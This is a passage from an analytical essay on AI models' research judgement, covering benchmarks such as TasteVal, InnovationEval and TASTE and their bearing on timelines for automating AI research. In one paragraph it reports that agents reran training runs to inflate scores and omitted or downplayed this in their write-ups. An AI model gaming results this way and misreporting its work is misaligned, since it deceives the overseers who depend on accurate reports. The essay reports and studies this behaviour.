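| 7 | 92% | 57% |

The two skills' scores appear to rise together for the first three periods, and the difference becomes obvious only once the lower curve is past half its ceiling. Anthropic's figure for the most open-ended programming tasks had reached 76% by May 2026, so any plateau in that measure is higher than that. This counts against a very low ceiling, at least for open-ended work in software.

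These measures are less reliable than the curve suggests, though. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, based on whether the user got what they wanted without having to make corrections. The claim about code quality is based on the opinions of staff, who don't all agree. Many of the open-ended tasks also have a clear result, such as a training job that stops crashing. A company can only plot the skills it can measure, so the skills Ord has in mind are the most likely to be missing from the chart. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, but considers a stall unlikely.

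In a small test of how reliable such curves are, Cheng and colleagues fitted them to the first 200 steps of training and predicted scores at step 350, after nearly twice as much computing. The predictions were good for mathematics but less dependable for programming and planning. Progress on the training tasks is therefore an unreliable way to predict progress on other tasks, even a short way ahead.

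### Whether taste comes from pre-training

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt writes from his own experience that models have quite bad taste and judgement in many fields, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. By taste he means making sensible decisions when the right one isn't obvious.

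He suggests that taste comes mostly from pre-training, or from RL in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. He guesses that pre-training improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If overall ability doubled every 3.4 months, as time horizons have recently, taste would double every 7 to 10 months. After two years, overall ability would have grown about 130-fold and taste only about 5- to 12-fold, if taste could be measured on such a scale.

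Greenblatt's evidence comes from trying to automate small AI safety projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The models made bad choices or rated something as good when it wasn't, and he often compensated by having them do far more work than a person with better judgement would have needed to do. On one hard AI research task, they spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

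This is one practitioner's report on his own projects, using software he wrote and models that are now several versions old. He also suspects that some of what looked like stupidity was misaligned behaviour or a side effect of poor rewards in training. His observation that judgement lags deserves some weight, because he works closely with the models and was revising his forecasts towards faster progress at the time. His explanation for the lag is much more speculative, but it is testable. If it is right, taste should improve when a developer releases a newly pre-trained model, and hardly at all when it does more RL on an old one in other fields.

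Greenblatt also gives a reason why weak transfer may not explain the whole gap between models' performance on software and on research plans. He distinguishes tasks that a model can check for itself as it works from tasks that only its developer can check during training. Both kinds can have an exact grader, but the model can write tests, find its mistakes and keep improving its answer only on the first kind. He thinks the performance gap between these two kinds is much larger than the gap between the second kind and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, models do far better on software partly because they can correct themselves as they work, and comparing software with research plans would make transfer from training look weaker than it is.

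### Telling partial transfer from none

A single comparison before and after training can't show whether transfer will continue. In the invented results below, a model gains 20, 40 and then 60 points on the easy-to-verify tasks it trains on, while its score on hard-to-verify tasks follows one of three paths.

| Amount of training | Gain on trained tasks | One-off gain only | Steady partial transfer | Lower plateau |
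| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | +20 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 2 units | +40 | +5 | +10 | +8 |
| 4 units | +60 | +5 | +15 | +9 |

After one unit of training, transfer is 25% in all three cases. After four units, it is 8% in the first, 25% in the second and 15% in the third. If transfer holds steady as training grows, skill is carrying over. If performance on hard-to-verify tasks improves at first and then stops improving, the model has probably learned only to present its answers better. Yin and colleagues' results on conversation look more like this second pattern, since the model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better, though its developers also used a different training recipe.

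To separate presentation from skill, researchers could train a control copy that is rewarded only for making its answers complete and well organised, then subtract its gain on hard-to-verify work from the other copies' gains. All the copies should start from the same pre-trained model, and experts should grade the work without knowing which copy produced it. The 300 expert judgements in Goel and colleagues' study of research plans took at most 225 hours. Repeating them at four amounts of training would take up to 900 hours, or $90,000 at $100 an hour, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

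## How good models are at research judgement

Greenblatt's own projects gave him the impression that models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. In 2026, four groups tested research judgement more systematically. The best model beat human experts at designing experiments to raise a score that a program could measure. Models did much worse when they had to find a new method, answer an open question or tell which research was worth doing. Skill at designing experiments to raise a score could speed up AI research a great deal if measurable goals are enough to guide it, as Patel believes. Otherwise, people will still have to direct the research.

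### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results. Each of its eight tasks gives the model a problem from AI development, such as selecting data for pre-training or predicting human preferences, and a program that scores solutions on a continuous scale. The model doesn't have to decide which problem is worth solving.

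The model under test only describes experiments in words, so that its programming skill doesn't affect the result. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model then plans its next experiment. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and 120 hours overall. The model sees its scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a set it never sees.

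Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits, after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading and without using AI to plan or interpret experiments. The expert baseline was the best attempt on each task, while each model's result was the average of its six runs, so the models were held to a higher standard than a typical expert's result.

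The main measure is how much computing a model saves:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

Two runs seldom end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker run's final score, counting the full 40 hours for the weaker run. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

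Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs enormously between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could have given different figures. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's result.

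They also compared final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. Those scores doubled only every 14.6 months, and the pace did not change significantly in December 2025. Both trends can hold because progress within a run slows down. For example, suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to reach 1.00. The two models below are hypothetical.

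| | Final score | Score used for the comparison | Expert's hours to reach it | Model's hours to reach it | Compute multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Newer model | 1.03 | 1.00 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |

The compute multiplier rises eightfold while the final score rises by about 8%. A multiplier that doubles every three months therefore means that models are reaching a given result much faster, but their best results may be improving far more slowly.

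The transcripts also show where the experts were still better. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was luck. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, which made it less likely to drop a bad idea halfway through.

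Predicting how an experiment will turn out also saves computing, since a researcher who can predict the result can skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, that the score won't change, and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. This part of taste is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

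### When nobody supplies the score

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at raising a metric, which is only part of research taste. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* made the same objection to earlier tests of AI research. It argued that success in research is often unclear, and that researchers have to recognise dead ends and consider unconventional approaches without a score to guide them.

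Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. They also had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known methods, and a few changed the structure of a known method. None contained a newly invented component.

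The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, or the tasks may not reward it. The lack of inventions therefore reflects the limits of the test more than it shows that models are less original than people.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection more directly by making "messy" versions of four tasks. They removed the scoring program and the data for checking progress, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available, so the lower figures understate how models would compare with people who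 also lacked it.

Without the score, both models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. This is a small piece of evidence against Wu's objection that people have to define the metric, because the model worked out a usable one from a description of the goal. But people still chose the goal, and Jaffe and Sherburn took care not to describe it too vaguely. If losing the score really halves the multiplier, the loss equals about three months of progress at the recent pace.

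### Finding a new method

Models did much worse when Epoch AI compared them with a published discovery. Its InnovationEval, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), requires an agent to devise a new technique for training a model after pre-training, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

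On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training significantly slower. The fairer figure is 15%, which Owen and Bye found by comparing scores after similar training times and excluding gains from outside the rules of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

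Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew what this would do. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An automated researcher saves much less time if people have to check everything it reports. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful prompts and tasks, so whether agents cheat may depend a lot on the set-up.

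A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short too, even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea or the implementation is at fault, and Fable 5.1 abandoned an idea that was known to work.

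But this was a single successful discovery. Many researchers try ideas for training methods, and mostly the good ones become known. Owen and Bye didn't compare the agents with people attempting the same task on the same budget, and a typical researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched SDPO either.

### Running a whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), the Princeton-led team whose agents had both their papers rejected, gave the agents even less to work with. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as an unpublished study without seeing the study. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unexpected kinds of data.

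Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and separate credits for chips. Researchers from the original studies then graded its papers as they would conference submissions, giving the persona paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents were good at the start of a project and at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, proposed hypotheses much like those the researchers had first considered, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. They did worse once early results were disappointing. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after about 5. The other considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests with artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion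 one reviewer called "a huge leap".

Feedback didn't help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment or a new approach. They also stopped with most of their money left. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235.

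Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a grader for RL, and they take the consistent rejections as a hint that one is possible. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as good, even though it would have a J of zero and be useless for training.

The experiment had other weaknesses. The graders may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. The agents had days for work that had taken the researchers months, and they could not report failure without writing a paper. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol found a realistic dataset, an improvement on Opus 4.8,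 but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before seeing any results, 12 of the team's collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had a 30% chance, both would still fail 49% of the time. The logs are better evidence than the number of rejections, because the same errors of judgement appeared in both papers, in earlier trial runs and with a different company's model.

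### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which projects are worth starting. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

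The test consists of 92 pairs drawn from 50 of those proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both ratings and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The model has to pick the one that the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, which is barely better than chance. The other models ranged from about 41% to a little under 60%. Guessing on 92 independent pairs would give 50% on average, and between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20. Some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so the sample is less informative than 92 independent pairs would be.

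Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. They calculated this from the ratings of researchers who had discussed the proposals with someone, but not with the person whose preference counted. The models hadn't discussed the proposals with anyone. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, a team member accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

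People found this hard too. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. In their recorded discussions, the most common source of disagreement was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations (23%). The second most common was different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty (21%). In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal.

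The disagreement also limits how well any model could score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two researchers agree 77% of the time, each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgement would therefore score about 87% on the test, which is marked against researchers' choices, and a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. If researchers share blind spots, the 87% figure overstates how often they are right.

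Some of the models' errors look fixable. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on whether a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often judged proposals on that anyway. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs, or about three more correct answers. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to think for longer.

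Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Apart from Fable 5, every model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range that luck could explain, including Claude Opus 5, one of the latest releases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all parts of research taste are doubling every few months. But the test is too small to detect moderate progress. If an older model's true accuracy were 60% and a newer model's were 70%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself.

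These scores are also evidence about whether developers could train models to choose better research. Suppose a grader rewards the proposal it prefers, and we treat the researchers' choices as correct. A grader with 60% accuracy then has a J of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while one with the researchers' own 77% accuracy would have a J of 0.54. RL can work with a J of 0.2 if the errors are random, but the models' errors here are partly systematic, so a model in training could learn to write proposals that answer the question neatly but aren't worth carrying out.

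### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in three of the tests and did better on some than others, so the choice of model doesn't explain the different results. On TasteVal its compute multiplier was 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), about level with the experts. On TASTE it did no better than chance, and in the shadow evaluations it wrote both rejected papers. Whether a test separates research from programming doesn't explain the results either, because Opus 4.8's multiplier on TasteVal was nearly the same, 0.80, when it wrote its own code.

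The tests differ in how much people had settled before the model started, and in what counted as success.

| Test | What people supplied | What decided the result | Human standard | Separate cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TasteVal | a problem and a score | the measured score | the best expert attempt on the same budget | 8 tasks |
| InnovationEval | a goal and a score | the measured score, with a check for copied ideas and inflated results | a published discovery | 1 discovery |
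| Shadow evaluations | a question | the opinion of researchers who had studied it | a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2 questions |
| TASTE | two finished proposals | one researcher's preference | other researchers, after discussion | 92 pairs from 50 proposals |

On TasteVal, a model gets full credit for any approach that works, even one experts would have advised against, whereas on TASTE it would lose a point for spotting a promising but unfashionable proposal. Expert opinion is also often unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

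A low score on TASTE therefore shows that a model disagrees with researchers, but not necessarily that the model is wrong. To find out, someone would have to carry out the proposals. The fellowship projects they were modelled on last four months, involve one or two researchers and have up to $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out all 50 proposals at that scale would take 200 to 400 months of researchers' time and up to $3 million in computing. Even then, people might disagree about which results were valuable.

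Unreliable experts can't fully explain the agents' poor results, because the agents also fell far short on the outcomes measured in InnovationEval. The main objections in the shadow evaluations were that the agents chose experiments and data poorly and reasoned weakly about negative reviews. These faults are more basic than choosing an unfashionable topic.

Feedback during the work probably matters at least as much. A model on TasteVal gets a score after each experiment, so it can make a poor choice, see the result and try something else, whereas a model on TASTE chooses once and learns nothing from the choice. The agents in the shadow evaluations could see whether an experiment had worked, but they had no score showing whether they were getting closer to answering the question. Greenblatt similarly distinguished tasks that a model can check as it works from tasks that it can't. The lower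 multipliers on the messy versions of TasteVal fit this explanation, although those results are too uncertain to confirm it. InnovationEval fits it less well, since its agents had scores and misused them.

The tests also use different human standards. Experts on TasteVal had the same 40 hours of computing as the models, while agents in the other two tests were compared with finished research that had already succeeded. Nobody has shown how often a good researcher would produce an acceptable paper in six days, or find a technique as useful as SDPO in 3,000 hours of chip time. If most would fail, the models are closer to human researchers than those two tests suggest.

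TasteVal is the most relevant of the four to Patel's argument, because AI companies have scores for many of the things they want to improve. It is better evidence about decision quality than OpenAI's internal success rates, which don't separate judgement from coding. But AI companies run many experiments at once on far more than one chip, and often wait much longer than ten minutes to learn whether a change helped. The agents' habit of dropping good ideas after a weak early test would be especially harmful there for ideas that, like the transformer, show much of their value only at large scale.

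## How progress on hard-to-verify tasks would change forecasts

If developers found a dependable way to train models on hard-to-verify work, AI could take over more jobs directly. A model that wrote sound business plans would bring the automation of most human work closer, even if AI research didn't speed up. The advance could also speed up AI research, which would bring forward later advances of every kind. A model with better judgement would notice more of its own mistakes, so it could finish longer tasks. Most short timelines rely mainly on faster AI research, because its effects compound.

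### The work that AI leaves unchanged

Suppose an AI research project takes 70 days of labour to write code and run experiments, and 30 to decide what to try and work out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 7 + 30 = 37 days instead of 100, which is 2.7 times as fast. This is the same bottleneck formula used for Anthropic's staff, and the table applies it to other cases.

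| Share of labour sped up | Sped up 10 times | Sped up 100 times | Done instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 70% of the work in AI research tenfold, the research as a whole goes 2.7 times faster. Making that 70% instantaneous would raise the overall speed-up only to 3.3 times, while extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.3 times. If the remaining work is mostly hard to verify, a moderate advance there would speed up AI research more than unlimited progress in programming.

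The effect of better judgement on a forecast depends on how far away the milestone was to begin with. A milestone six years away at the old pace is 2.2 years away if faster coding raises the pace to 2.7 times the old one, and 1.1 years away if better judgement raises it further to 5.3 times. Better judgement saves only about a year in this case, because faster coding has already saved nearly four. For a milestone 30 years away at the old pace, the same step from 2.7 to 5.3 would save more than five years.

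The formula assumes that the shares stay fixed and that AI's strengths can't make up for its weaknesses, so it may be too pessimistic. But it also assumes that a faster team never runs short of chips for its experiments. If, for illustration, progress grew only with the square root of labour when computing power stayed the same, the speed-ups of 2.7 and 5.3 would shrink to 1.6 and 2.3.

### Longer tasks through repaired mistakes

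A model's time horizon depends on how often it makes mistakes and on how many of them it repairs. Suppose it makes a serious mistake about once in every 100 hours' worth of human work, and any mistake it leaves in place ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is e^(−t/100), which falls to 50% at 69 hours. If the model notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the horizon becomes

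69 hours / (1 − r)

| Share of mistakes repaired | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| none | 69 hours |
| 50% | 139 hours |
| 75% | 277 hours |
| 90% | 693 hours |
| 99% | 6,931 hours |

Repairing 50% of mistakes instead of none doubles the horizon, and so does repairing 99% instead of 98%. So if a model gets steadily better at repairs, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which forecasters call superexponential growth. A model that repaired every mistake would have no limit on its horizon. Greenblatt makes this argument without the formula, and thinks it already applies to large programming tasks, where the model can see from a failed test that something is wrong.

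On hard-to-verify work, a model has to rely on judgement to notice its mistakes, and noticing them may not be enough. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, for example, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Training models to recognise and fix such mistakes could greatly lengthen their horizons. In the table, raising the share of mistakes fixed from 50% to 90% makes the horizon five times as long.

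Forecasts based on time horizons are very sensitive to how those horizons are assumed to grow. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter in another model, which sets whether horizons grow superexponentially, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to estimate this parameter, and favors more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up people's work.

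### Greenblatt's update in spring 2026

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. By full automation he means that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. He put this at perhaps 26%, and gave 30% to a weaker milestone, parity, at which losing its human researchers would hurt a company less than having to use only the AI of 2020.

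A year earlier, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had cut his probability for the same date from 25% to about 15%. He did so partly because he saw only about a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028.

Greenblatt changed his mind in 2026 mostly because of what models had done in programming. Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt also had models attempt two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour each. The models did what seemed to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they came close to a large commercial program in some respects, or even beat it, but left bugs and missing features. The code was also low quality, and although Greenblatt had spent an hour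 or two writing guidance, he had to remind the models of their priorities and push them to continue.

He attributes the models' success to easy checking, which helps both in training and at work, when the model can keep testing and fixing its program until its budget runs out. A bad decision then wastes time but seldom ruins the project. Several copies of the model can write tests separately, which makes it less likely that one faulty test will mislead them all. The method suits software that a model can build through many small improvements. It works less well for software that depends on a clever algorithm or on many computers working in step, because such software needs a good overall design.

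Greenblatt's estimates suggest that a model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on the type of task. On easy-to-verify programming tasks that needed no new ideas, he estimated that the horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had expected about four times. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so a 20-fold gap implies 240 hours, or six working weeks. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's, which would be 4 to 6 hours for the same model.

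These long horizons come with low reliability. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on such programming tasks, even those that would take people years or decades. For a 90% success rate, he expected the horizon to be only hours or days. A company that gave a model a task that would take people a decade would have to accept a high chance of failure or have people check the work along the way.

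Greenblatt thinks that fairly little AI research is of this kind. Models can write an efficient version of a precisely specified experiment, build internal tools, or test prompts against a cheap benchmark. Speeding up a full-scale training run doesn't qualify, because only expensive runs can show whether a change has done harm. He is unsure about building RL environments, since it isn't easy to tell whether one is sound. He expects excellent performance on these tasks alone to speed up research moderately until something else limits it. He doesn't estimate their share of research, but if it were 30%, even unlimited speed on that part would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

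Greenblatt's probability nearly doubled partly because he took the results as a sign that RL works better than he had thought and that models are more capable in general. He also saw in them a real case of superexponential growth, which had begun earlier than he expected. And he thinks much of today's progress comes from research that needs few clever ideas, so AI that resembled very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a lot. He found the models' judgement poor and slow to improve, which was evidence for a lower probability, so his update is not an example of progress on hard-to-verify work shortening a timeline.

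He wrote that if AI could learn more from expensive experiments than the best human researchers do, research would speed up massively and might become fully automated. He equated this ability with having the research taste of top experts, and in spring it seemed to him at least several years away at the current rate. A few months later, the best model on TasteVal needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt. TasteVal's experiments are far less expensive than the ones he had in mind, so this result may not mean that the ability he described has arrived early.

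Greenblatt's median for parity was early 2031, about a year later than METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's. He warned that his numbers weren't very stable, and he had moved towards longer timelines in the week before he published them. By August, forecasters were citing a private estimate of his that AI made AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. If that estimate is right, the bottleneck formula implies that AI sped up at least 41% of the labour, or 46% if it made that part ten times faster. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was also well above the speed-up he had forecast for the year, so he might now give higher probabilities than he did in the spring.

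### Research taste as a separate quantity

METR's research note treats software engineering and research taste as a single ability, and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) models them separately. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In this model, coding is automated first, with the arrival of the Automated Coder. At that point, a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI must then acquire research taste to reach a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI.

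In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a simple way to date the Automated Coder. It starts from the factor by which AI speeds up coding, known as uplift, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the present uplift at 2 and the final uplift at 20, with the amount above 1 doubling every 5 months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table compares this with other starting points in the update.

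| Source of the present uplift | Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder, counting from August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper end of a METR study | 1.2 | 5 months | about May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 | 5 months | about May 2028 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 3.5 months | about May 2027 |

These dates are two years apart, while one assumption about time horizons can make a difference of 21 years. But the calculation covers only coding, and progress on hard-to-verify work would mostly affect how long it takes to get from automated coding to automated research.

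The full model has two main settings for research taste: how fast models' taste improves as they become more capable, and how many times more useful a top researcher's taste is than a typical researcher's. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, raised the first from 2.1 to 2.3 and the second from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, the organisation behind TasteVal. Kokotajlo kept the first at 3. Direct evidence about taste changed Lifland's settings by about 10%, much less than the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's values for the first setting.

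The same update also added a delay to the model for training a new AI system with each improved method, which reduced the chance of a very fast acceleration. Better judgement would not remove that delay. Lifland thought that a shortage of data might also lengthen timelines a little, because in the model, data improves in step with training methods. Overall, the group's forecast timelines became only slightly shorter.

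Forecasts moved much more in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR estimated.

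METR's estimate mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so this large update again relied on easy-to-verify work. The update is reasonable if faster progress on such work also speeds up the development of research taste, but too large if taste improves at its own slower pace. Mowshowitz, who describes taste as the main limiting factor in these discussions, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

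The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates for Anthropic, AI would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt forecast and well below the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues inferred. Cotra herself wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026).

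Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have given too much weight to tasks that a program can score. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If he is right, progress on easy-to-verify work increasingly overstates progress towards automated research.

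Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shortened his forecast in 2026, partly because of evidence about research taste. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that in May he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He considered most AI research routine engineering, and said AI had not yet produced an idea on the scale of the transformer. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that by October he thought 2027 more likely than 2028, citing TasteVal's three-month doubling time and mathematical results that looked creative.

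Clark's company made the model that did best on TasteVal, and the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. His change of mind shows how a forecaster might respond to progress in judgement, though TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose research problems.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the feedback loop

Forecasters can agree about how well models will do research and still expect very different dates. In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, whereas Erdil's median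 was 2040.

Although the last segment of the conversation is about whether AI research is verifiable, Erdil traced most of the disagreement to his doubt that better AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to make the AI so much better at using those resources that the next one came sooner, for many rounds. Erdil described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months.

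That is a 20-fold speed-up. By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to speed up at least 95% of research labour to achieve it, so models would need to do nearly all the hard-to-verify parts. Even that might not be enough if computing power stayed fixed. If progress then grew with the square root of labour, a 20-fold speed-up would take 400 times as much labour, and if it grew with the fourth root, 160,000 times as much. Erdil's objection could therefore hold even if models had perfect judgement.

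The outcome also depends on whether AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Suppose AI has taken over all AI research and takes six months to double efficiency on the same chips for the first time.

| How each doubling compares with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- |
| takes 20% less time | 27 months |
| takes the same time | 5 years |
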